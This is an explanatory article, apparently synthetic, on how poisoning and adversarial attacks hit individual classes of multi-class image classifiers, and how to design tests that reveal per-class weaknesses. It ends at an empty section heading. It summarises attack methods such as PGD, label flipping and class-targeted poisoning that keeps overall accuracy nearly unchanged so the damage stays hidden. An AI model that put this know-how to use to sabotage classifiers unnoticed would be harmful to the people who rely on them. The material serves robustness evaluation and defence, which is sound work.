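# Per-class vulnerability of multi-class classifiers to poisoning and adversarial attacks

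## Multi-class classifiers and the two kinds of attack

A multi-class classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, road signs by their meaning, or handwritten digits by their value. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from examples that people have labelled. An attacker can interfere either during training or afterwards, at test time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. In an adversarial attack, the attacker slightly changes an input so that the trained classifier mislabels it, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers tend to report the damage from either attack as an average over all classes, which can hide large differences between classes.

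### How scores become a label

A classifier for K classes computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as $\arg\max_k g_k(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $g_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$. Neural networks usually convert the raw scores into positive values that add up to one, using the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all K results.

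A toy classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck might give a photograph the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "cat". An attacker can cause an error by raising either of the other two scores above the cat score, and for this photograph the dog score needs the smaller increase.

A confusion matrix records how often each kind of error happens. The matrix below shows invented counts for a test set with 100 images of each class.

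| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Dog | 12 | 85 | 3 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 97 |

Each row of the matrix counts the images of one true class. Of the 100 cats, 80 were labeled correctly, so the accuracy for cats is 80%, and most of the others were labeled "dog". The correct answers lie on the diagonal, and their sum divided by 300 gives the overall accuracy, 87.3%. Each column counts the images that received one label. For example, 105 images were labeled "dog", and 20 of those were not dogs. A per-class test therefore has to measure two errors separately: images of the class that get another label, and images of other classes that get its label. The effect of an attack is the difference between the matrices computed with and without it.

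### Attacks at test time

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could just replace the cat with a picture of a truck, so researchers set a perturbation limit. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. This is an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the largest change to any single value. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the length of the whole change, treated as one long vector. For *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted limits already used in the field, reasoning that the true label should stay the same anywhere within them. They concede that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

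An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the success rates of the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

Most strong attacks use gradients. Training computes how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) responds to each weight of the network, and moves the weights to make it smaller. A gradient attack holds the weights still, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves the pixels to make it larger. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit:

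$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection back into the allowed range. A targeted attack changes the pixels to *lower* the loss for the attacker's chosen wrong class.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model completely. Even then, the measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but at a limit of 8/255 its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs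 that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack is named. Strictly, it should count only the inputs that *no* permitted change can push into a wrong class, but Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is intractable in general. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where it failed.

That bound can be very loose, and for years it often was. Croce and Hein attribute part of the problem to two weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size can be a bad choice, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, is almost flat when the softmax value of the correct class is extremely close to 1. The gradient then rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any label, so a network can look robust only because of rounding.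 One defended CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 79.67% under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

That set is AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
2. the same method with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
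3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries out random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and more than 30 in 8 of those. AutoAttack became a standard largely because nobody has to tune it, which removes the easiest way to run a weak attack, whether by accident or on purpose. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted it, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models from that leaderboard, still describes it as widely accepted. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison reaches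 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption puts the highest robust accuracy at 64%.

AutoAttack is a minimum test and can still overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from the leaderboard if they have zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because standard attacks do badly against them. Testing such defences requires an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence.

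The main defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the training program attacks the current network, typically with PGD, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$, with $\delta$ restricted to permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training, compared with the 87.3% reported above for adversarial training. Across the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, Bunzel finds that accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than for normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

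### Attacks at training time

A poisoning attacker plants samples in the training data, perhaps through a public dataset or a feedback button, rather than altering the input that the classifier later gets wrong. Somebody else then trains the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by goal. Availability attacks lower accuracy broadly, until the model is of little use. Targeted attacks aim at particular test inputs, often a single one, and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Backdoor attacks make the model give a chosen label whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test on clean data won't reveal the backdoor.

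These categories don't specify which wrong class the attacker wants. Each sample has only one wrong class in a two-class problem, but nine in a ten-class problem. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) introduced the term error specificity for this distinction in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. In error-generic poisoning, the attacker accepts any misclassification, while in error-specific poisoning, the attacker wants samples misclassified as a specific class.

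Both kinds of attack can be written as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level is ordinary training on the poisoned data. The outer level searches for the poison that makes the trained model do what the attacker wants on a separate validation set. In a generic attack, the attacker maximises the loss on the validation set with its correct labels. In a specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation set with the desired wrong answers and minimises the loss.

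Muñoz-González and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on multi-class logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using 1,000 training images per run from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The generic attack added up to 60 poisoning points and almost doubled the overall error rate. The specific attack aimed to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, regardless of the effect on other digits. It added up to 40 poisoning points, which started as 3s and 8s with their labels swapped, and raised the error rate for 8s from about 20% to 50%. Comparing the confusion matrices before and after poisoning showed that most of the additional misclassified 8s were read as 3s, while the error rate for 3s rose slightly.

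The 40 poisoning points in that experiment made up less than 4% of the training set but about a fifth of the two classes involved, because a random thousand digits contain only about 200 3s and 8s. A poisoning budget given as a percentage should therefore state whether it refers to the whole set or one class. The result also may not hold for deep networks. When the same team added 10 points to a task with three digit classes, the linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3%, while the error of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, increased only slightly.

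Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the labels are wrong. In a dirty-label attack, at least some poisoned samples carry a label that a person would reject, such as a 3 labeled as an 8. Most backdoor attacks change both the image and the label. A clean-label attack alters only the images and leaves every label correct, so a person who checks the labels finds no errors. In feature collision, a technique that Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker alters training images until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of the targeted test input. After training, the network tends to give that input the label of the altered images.

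### Source, target and victim

The *source class* is the true class of the input under attack, and the *target class* is the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output. An untargeted attack has a source class but no target class. A *victim class* is a source class whose accuracy the attacker tries to lower without affecting the accuracy of the other classes. In the MNIST example, 8 is both the source class and the victim class, and 3 is the target class.

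Papers use "target class" in opposite senses. In papers on adversarial examples, including Croce and Hein, it means the wrong class that the attack aims for. In work on poisoning, the "target" is often the test input that the attacker wants misclassified, so some papers call that input's true class the target class and the wrong label the "poison class". A table headed "success rate by target class" can therefore show either which classes are easy to attack or which are easy to imitate, and readers can only tell which by checking how the paper built its attack. "Targeted" is also ambiguous. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it for attacks on a specific set of samples, and note that Papernot and colleagues used it in 2016 for attacks that aim at a specific wrong class.

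### The datasets

Most of the evidence on individual classes comes from a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 training images per class and, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, exactly 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 finer classes. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 photographs of road signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues note in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark* that its 43 classes differ in frequency, as they do on real roads. The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, and its validation images serve as the test set.

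| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | $\ell_\infty$ limit on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 8/255 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 60 to 750 | none |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 4/255 |

The third column matters most for a per-class measurement because a single misclassified image changes the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 class by a tenth of a percentage point, and that of an ImageNet class by two points. Strong attacks are also slow, so researchers often run them on only part of the test set. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, which is enough for an overall average but leaves about one image per class.

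## Why an attack on a few classes leaves concentrated risk

An attacker rarely needs every class to fail. Someone who wants cars to miss stop signs gains nothing from errors on other signs, and those errors would make the attack easier to notice. An attack confined to one class can make the classifier get every example of that class wrong while barely changing its overall accuracy.

### How an average dilutes a failure

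Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the class accuracies:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, a_k$$

Overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, weighted by each class's share of the test set. Suppose a classifier for 43 equally common road signs reads every sign correctly until an attack makes it misread all the stop signs. Overall accuracy falls by 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points. With 1,000 equally common classes, the same failure lowers it by only 0.1 points. Real classes are often unequal in size, and failures on the rare ones lower overall accuracy even less. In GTSRB, misclassifying every example in one of the smallest classes lowers it by less than a twelfth as much as doing so in one of the largest.

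Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) measured this dilution in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and never sees the data. The researchers split CIFAR-10 among 50 participants, and the malicious ones labelled all their dog images as cats. With 40% of the participants malicious, the final model classified no dog images correctly, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

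That drop is smaller than the weighted sum predicts. The unpoisoned model recognised about 69% of the dogs, so misclassifying them all should have lowered overall accuracy by about 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9. Accuracy on other classes must have risen to make up the difference. Most of the gain was probably in cats, because a model that predicts "cat" more often also classifies more real cats correctly. Runs with 10% malicious participants fit this explanation. In all three CIFAR-10 pairings tested, accuracy for the source class fell by a little over 6 points, accuracy for the target class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and the change across all the remaining classes together was at most 0.34 points.

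Tolpegin and colleagues expect such attacks to be much stealthier with 100 or more classes. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic supports it, since each class usually contributes less to overall accuracy when there are more classes. Defence papers now routinely assume this kind of attacker. For example, *GShield* (2025), a defence for federated learning, considers one who redirects one source class to one target class and leaves overall performance largely intact.

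### Average risk and attacker-chosen risk

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so a risk estimate also needs costs. Let $s_k$ be the attack success rate on inputs from class $k$, and $c_k$ the cost of an error on such an input. There are two natural ways to combine them:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_{k} w_k\, c_k\, s_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{chosen}} = \max_k\; c_k\, s_k$$

The average risk is the expected loss per attempt when the attacked inputs have the same class proportions as the test set. The attacker-chosen risk is the expected loss per attempt when the attacker picks the class. If ten classes are equally common, every error has a loss of 1, and the attack succeeds 5% of the time in nine classes and 90% of the time in the tenth, the average risk is 0.135 and the attacker-chosen risk is 0.9.

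With K equal classes, the attacker-chosen risk can be up to K times the average risk, because each class contributes only 1/K of its risk to the average. An average attack success rate of 0.1% over 1,000 classes is therefore possible even if every attack on one class succeeds. When all errors are equally harmful, the attacker-chosen risk depends only on the weakest class, so worst-class scores are worth reporting.

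The harm an error does usually depends on the wrong label as well as the true one. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, point out that labelling a malicious program as benign does more harm than the reverse. They record these harms in a matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the harm to whoever deployed the model when an attacker turns an input of class $j$ into one that the model labels $k$. The attacker-chosen risk is then the maximum of $C_{jk}\,s_{jk}$ over all pairs of source and target class.

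Zhang and Evans use this matrix to define a measure that removes part of the dilution. In its simplest form, every cost is 0 or 1. An image counts as robust if a mathematical proof rules out every permitted change that would lead to a costly label. The *cost-sensitive robust error* is the share of images without such a proof, counting only images from classes that have at least one costly wrong label. If the only error that matters is a stop sign read as a speed limit, the error rate is a share of the stop signs, and the other 42 classes don't lower it. For costs other than 0 and 1, Zhang and Evans add up the costs of all the wrong labels that the proof fails to rule out, and average the total over the same images. The result is still an average, so it can conceal a weak class if several classes matter.

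The matrix can also represent the attacker's incentives. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) takes a zero to mean that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that error. But the attacker's gain is not the same as the defender's harm. A thief who wants to pass a face-recognition gate cares about getting in, however much that harms the owner. The maximum of cost times success is therefore a pessimistic estimate, because it assumes an attacker who wants to do the most harm and knows how.

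*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) proves its result on targeted adversarial risk separately for each pair of source and target classes, and notes that the result therefore also holds for the average risk. However, a high or low average doesn't determine the risk for any particular pair.

### Poisoning one class and sparing the rest

The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues lists single-class poisoning as a category of its own, separate from attacks that degrade the whole model, and considers it particularly worrying in biometric systems and medical diagnosis. The clearest example comes from a different Zhao. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, designed attacks for two goals:

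- make the model assign almost every input to one target class, which they call the "supplanter" class;
- lower the accuracy of one victim class while preserving the accuracy of the others.

They introduced a metric for each goal. The *change-to-target rate* of a class is the increase, after poisoning, in the share of its images that the model assigns to the target class. The *change-from-target rate* is the fall in a class's accuracy, in percentage points. (The printed formula makes a fall negative, but the tables report falls as positive numbers.) "Target" means the wrong label in the first name and the class under attack in the second.

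Measuring overall accuracy is enough to detect the first attack. Zhao and Lao further trained a network with 74.87% accuracy on ImageNet on a single poisoned image. Within 20 passes, its accuracy fell to 6.73%, and the average change-to-target rate was 85.60%.

The second attack is harder because poison from a single class tends to affect accuracy on the other classes too. Zhao and Lao therefore take an equal number of images from every class and alter the pixels of each image to raise the network's score for its true class. Images from the non-victim classes keep their correct labels, and training on them helps preserve the network's accuracy on those classes. For images from the victim class, the attack also lowers the score for the target class, then labels the images as that class. For example, the network trains on truck images that have been altered to score higher as trucks and lower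 as airplanes, but are labelled "airplane".

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, truck was the victim class and airplane the target class. Zhao and Lao compared their attack with two simpler ones that change labels but not pixels. The last column below averages their ten class results.

| Attack | Fall for trucks | Largest fall in another class | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on all poisoned images | 18.42 points | 32.65 (deer) | 14.9 |
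| Wrong labels on poisoned trucks only | 8.01 points | 2.67 (dog) | 0.3 |
| Zhao and Lao's attack | 51.14 points | 5.27 (deer) | 5.5 |

Ranked by overall accuracy, the first attack is by far the most dangerous, but it harms trucks much less than the third attack does. Trucks account for 5.1 of the 5.5 points that the third attack takes off the overall score, and three of the other nine classes improve. Airplanes improve the most, by 7.07 points. This surprised Zhao and Lao, but it probably has the same cause as the gain for cats in federated learning. A network that has learned to predict "airplane" more often will identify more of the real airplanes, but its "airplane" predictions will be less reliable.

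The weak effect of simple label flipping in the second row depends on the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. When Zhao and Lao made the learning rate ten times larger, mislabelling only the trucks cut truck accuracy by 41.30 points, while the fall in overall accuracy works out at 3.0 points. At that rate, label flipping does most of the damage to the target class that the optimised attack in the table does, and it lowers overall accuracy less, so an attacker may not need the optimised images.

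The 51-point drop is not a reliable forecast for a real system. The experiment started with a network already trained to 81.05% accuracy and only fine-tuned it on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. With a tenth of them poisoned, truck accuracy fell by 7.89 points. The threat model also assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and the clean data, although Zhao and Lao say that the architecture and the pre-trained weights are enough. Truck was the only victim class in these CIFAR-10 results, so they don't show whether cat or ship would have been easier to attack.

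By the same averaging, the run with a tenth of the images poisoned lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, too little to suggest an attack. Zhao and Lao suggest periodic checks of a model's accuracy as a possible defence against poisoning, but to detect their own second attack, such a check would have to measure each class separately. The gap between the victim class's loss and the overall loss is even wider on ImageNet, where adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones cut the victim class's accuracy by 62 points. That loss alone lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Zhao and Lao found the other classes harder to protect on ImageNet, which is unsurprising because 100 images can't include one from each of 1,000 classes.

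### Poisoning whole classes without touching a label

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) caused a far more complete failure while leaving every label correct. They studied faint noise that a person could add to photographs before publishing them, to stop a company that collects the photographs from training a useful model on them. The "attacker" here may be the owner of the data.

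The noise differs from image to image, but within a class it follows a pattern simple enough for a linear classifier to tell the classes apart by the noise alone. The network learns this pattern instead of the object because the pattern is easier to learn. Test images don't contain the noise, so what the network learned doesn't help it classify them. When Yu and colleagues added such noise to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, test accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54%.

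They then poisoned only one, three or five of the ten classes, chosen at random, and reported accuracy separately for the poisoned and clean classes. The overall accuracy in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Poisoned classes | Accuracy, clean classes | Accuracy, poisoned classes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 2.7% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 0.6% | 66.0% |
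| 5 | 93.2% | 2.9% | 48.1% |

An older type of noise, optimised to minimise the training loss, gave results within about half a point of these. In both cases the damage stayed almost entirely inside the poisoned classes. The 85.5% score in the first row comes from a classifier that is excellent on nine classes and fails almost completely on the tenth, but a mediocre classifier that is equally unreliable on every class could get the same score.

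Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the placement of the poison matters. Poisoning one class alters 10% of the training set. When they altered twice as many images, 20% of the set, drawn at random from all classes, the network reached 94.0% accuracy. A network trained on only the unaltered 80% reached 93.9%. The altered images taught the network almost nothing, but they had practically no effect on accuracy because every class still had plenty of clean examples. This is another reason to state a poison budget for each class as well as for the whole training set.

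The dilution is most extreme in Yu and colleagues' test on faces, which used the WebFace dataset and treated each of its 10,575 identities as a class. They poisoned the training images of 50 people, and the network then recognised those people 13.6% of the time, compared with over 80% for everyone else. If all identities had equally many test images, this would lower overall accuracy by roughly 0.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily occur between two training runs on the same clean data.

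In these class-by-class experiments, the poisoner controlled every training image of the affected classes. That is plausible for people protecting their own photographs, but much less so for an outsider tampering with a public dataset. The two accuracy figures in each row are also averages. With a clean-class average of 94.7%, one of the nine clean classes could still have lost several points, and readers can't tell whether the damage spread to the classes that most resemble the poisoned one.

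### Classes that nobody attacked

Risk can also be concentrated in classes that were not tested. Suppose a tester attacks five of ten equal classes and succeeds 20% of the time. The success rate over all ten classes could be anywhere from 10%, if every attack on the other five fails, to 60%, if every one succeeds, and the rate for a single untested class could be as high as 100%. Testing more images from the same five classes would make the 20% estimate more precise but barely narrow the range for all ten.

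The ordinary confusion matrix is an unsafe substitute for testing which classes are easiest to attack. Tolpegin and colleagues examined whether label flipping works best on classes that the model already mixes up. For each dataset they chose one pair that the unpoisoned model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. On CIFAR-10 the model had mistaken 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet relabeling airplanes as birds reduced accuracy more than relabeling dogs as cats at four of the six poisoning levels compared. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the most successful attack was on the middle pair, which had fewer than half as many ordinary confusions as the top pair. They conclude that the weakest pair is hard for an attacker to identify in advance. It is equally hard for a tester. The study covered only three of the 90 ordered pairs in each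 ten-class dataset, which is too few to show that ordinary confusion is useless as a predictor.

In poisoning, the boundary between attacked and untouched classes isn't even firm, since poison in some classes can raise attack success in others.

Even among the inputs that a test covers, spreading the effort evenly can miss vulnerable ones. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) gives an example with individual recordings rather than classes, using a spiking network, which passes information along as timed pulses. Moving from the original recordings to closely neighbouring versions of them raised the expected accuracy slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because more errors disappeared than appeared. But 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had originally classified correctly had at least one neighbour that it got wrong. With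 100 random neighbours per recording, a tester would find about 7.6 of those 13 on average. Using the same 8,400 queries on only the quarter of recordings with the narrowest margins, 21 in all, would find about 9.4. This doesn't show that vulnerability is concentrated in the same way across classes, but an average over classes can also hide losses in some behind gains in others.

### When an average is enough

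There is a reasonable objection to all this. If every error costs the same and the attacker can't choose which inputs to attack, then the average attack success rate times that cost is the expected loss, and the differences between classes make no difference to it. This is correct as far as it goes. Both conditions matter, and the appropriate measure changes when either one fails:

| | Attacker can't choose the class | Attacker can choose the class |
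|---|---|---|
| **All errors cost the same** | average success rate | highest success rate in any class |
| **Costs differ** | average weighted by cost | highest product of cost and success rate |

The top left cell also has a third condition, that each class is as common in use as it is in the test set. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but few real applications are so balanced. If the shares differ, an average still works when weighted by the real shares, but computing it requires the success rate for each class anyway.

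An average over random inputs is a sensible summary for some uses. A researcher comparing how well two general-purpose training methods resist attacks, with no application in mind, has no basis for treating some errors as worse than others. The average is also adequate when an attack degrades all classes about equally, because it is then close to the maximum.

The assumption that all errors have equal costs is the harder one to justify in practice. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) notes that in most applications some kinds of error matter more than others. In its experiments, attacks designed to raise the expected cost still worked on image classifiers that had been adversarially trained with targeted attacks.

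The paper also says that much of its analysis assumes an attacker who knows the costs. Real attackers may know them only roughly, and the label-flipping results suggest they may not know which class is weakest either. An attacker who chooses badly does less than the maximum damage, so the true risk often lies between the values given by the two formulas. For poisoning, though, it is hard to argue that the attacker has no choice, because anyone who flips labels has to decide which ones to flip.

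Sometimes the attacker's purpose fixes the class in advance. Someone who writes a malicious program needs that program to pass as benign, and can't switch to a different source class that the classifier handles worse. The relevant number is then the success rate for that one pair of classes. It may be far from both the average and the maximum, and a tester can only get it by measuring that pair.

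## Designing a test that can detect differences between classes

To measure the risk for a particular class or pair of classes, a tester must decide before running any attack what the attacker wants and knows, what to compare, how much the attacker may change, how many images to attack and, for poisoning, how many models to retrain. Almost any test will produce a different score for each class, even if the classes are equally vulnerable. The scores are useful only if the differences would mostly reappear with other images or another training run.

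### The attacker's goal and knowledge

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal determines what counts as a success. If an attacker needs images of cats to be classified as trucks, getting 90% of them classified as dogs does not count.

The tester must also decide how to treat inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Robust accuracy counts them as failures, so a class with low ordinary accuracy starts at a disadvantage. Reporting both accuracies for each class makes this visible. The same problem is easier to overlook in poisoning tests. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data to make a network give individual test images a chosen wrong label. For 1,135 of their 9,000 combinations of test image and target class,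 a network trained on clean data already gave the target label. They removed these combinations before comparing target classes, because each would have counted as a success without any poisoning.

Attackers range from white-box to "no-box", who neither know the model nor have access to it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately. Strong attacks also matter for comparing classes, because a weak attack can miss vulnerable images more often in one class than in another, making the first class look more robust than it is.

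Even strong attacks need checking class by class. Croce and colleagues built a warning into AutoAttack that appears when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, which suggests the gradients were misleading. But the threshold applies to the whole test set, so with ten equal classes, a problem confined to one class would have to lower that class's robust accuracy by more than 2 points to trigger the warning. A tester can avoid this by computing the drop for each class.

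White-box results are a poor guide to what a less informed attacker can do. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) compared poisoning attacks under common conditions. One of them, Bullseye Polytope, places the network's internal representations of the poisoned images around that of the test image. It succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the part of the network that computes these representations, and in 8.5% against networks the attacker hadn't seen. Both figures are averages over random classes, so they don't show whether the same classes are weakest in both settings.

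### Classes or ordered pairs

A test can compare source classes, target classes or ordered pairs of the two. Comparing source classes helps identify which inputs need protection, and comparing target classes helps identify which labels an attacker can most easily make the model assign wrongly. Pairs are necessary when only a specific error matters. They are ordered because making a model classify cats as dogs may be much easier than the reverse.

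K classes form K(K−1) ordered pairs of source and target classes, which is 90 for CIFAR-10, 1,806 for the 43 road signs of GTSRB and 999,000 for ImageNet. Testing all 90 with adversarial examples is feasible, since it takes nine targeted attacks per image. Poisoning usually requires new training runs for each pair, and few testers have the resources to do them all.

Earlier papers often tested only one pair of source and target classes. The feature collision experiments, for example, mostly used airplane as the source and frog as the target. For each trial in their new benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead drew a test image, a target class and one of ten trained networks at random, and they averaged each result over 100 trials. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but 100 trials provide only about one per pair and ten per source class, which is too few to compare classes.

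They also concluded that success rates "change dramatically" under random sampling of pairs, but their numbers are weak evidence for this. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on the original pair and 92% on random pairs. For the related convex polytope attack, the rates were 83% and 88%, a difference of about one standard error. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence. When they attacked images of ships, the average success rate was 67% for the hardest target class and 93% for the easiest.

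If testers cannot run every pair, they should balance the sample so that no class looks weak merely because it was paired with classes that make attacks easier. One way is to arrange the classes in random order around a circle, choose a few step lengths at random, and pair each source class with the classes that many places ahead of it. With 43 classes and five step lengths, this gives 215 pairs, and every class appears five times as a source and five times as a target. The test should also include any pairs for which a successful attack would be exceptionally harmful, but testers should report these separately because including them in the average would distort it.

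Such a sample estimates the average for each class reasonably well, but the single weakest pair has only a 12% chance of being among the 215. If 18 pairs were equally weak and scattered at random, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. A tester who is worried about the weakest pair can use the sample to identify suspicious source classes, then test all of their target classes on new images.

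### Budgets, ceilings and floors

An attack that always succeeds or always fails can't show which classes are weaker. These problems are known as ceiling and floor effects. An undefended CIFAR-10 network usually has close to zero robust accuracy in every class at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so a per-class table at that limit would show almost no difference between classes.

Xu and colleagues encountered a ceiling effect when poisoning dog images. They ranked the images by how often networks classified them correctly during clean training, then attacked the highest- and lowest-ranked images with different poison budgets, expressed as shares of the whole training set.

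| Poison budget | Success, images usually classified correctly | Success, images usually misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The gap between the two groups is 40 points at a 0.1% budget, but at 1% they look about equally vulnerable, so testing only at 1% would have missed the difference. Both groups are images within one class, but a comparison between classes would face the same ceiling effect. Floor effects are just as common. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on poisoned data, five of the six attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, far too few to compare classes.

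For adversarial examples, a tester can cover every budget at once by using a minimum-norm attack, which, like FAB in AutoAttack, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Let $d(x_i)$ be the size of the smallest change found for image $x_i$, or zero if the model already gets it wrong. The robust accuracy of class $k$ at any limit $\varepsilon$ is then the share of its $n_k$ images that needed a larger change:

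$$\rho_k(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending such curves until the attack succeeds on every image. This also checks the attack itself. With a large enough limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

The curves of two classes can cross, in which case neither class is weaker at every limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that such crossings affect the rankings of whole models. When the limits were moved away from those used on RobustBench, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under $\ell_2$ attacks, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The paper didn't compare classes, but there's no reason to expect class rankings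 to be more stable. The tester should therefore choose one main limit in advance, to avoid the temptation to report whichever limit gives the widest gap.

A test should state its poison budget as both a number of poisoned images and a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while the success rate of a clean-label backdoor attack rose from about 6% to 92%.

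Equal budgets are right for comparing how vulnerable classes are, but real attackers may have more access to some classes than to others. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest supplier provided 5 of the frog pictures and 14 of the dog pictures. Someone who controlled that supplier could poison nearly three times as large a share of the dog pictures as of the frog pictures, and a test of realistic risk would have to account for this difference.

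### How many images each class needs

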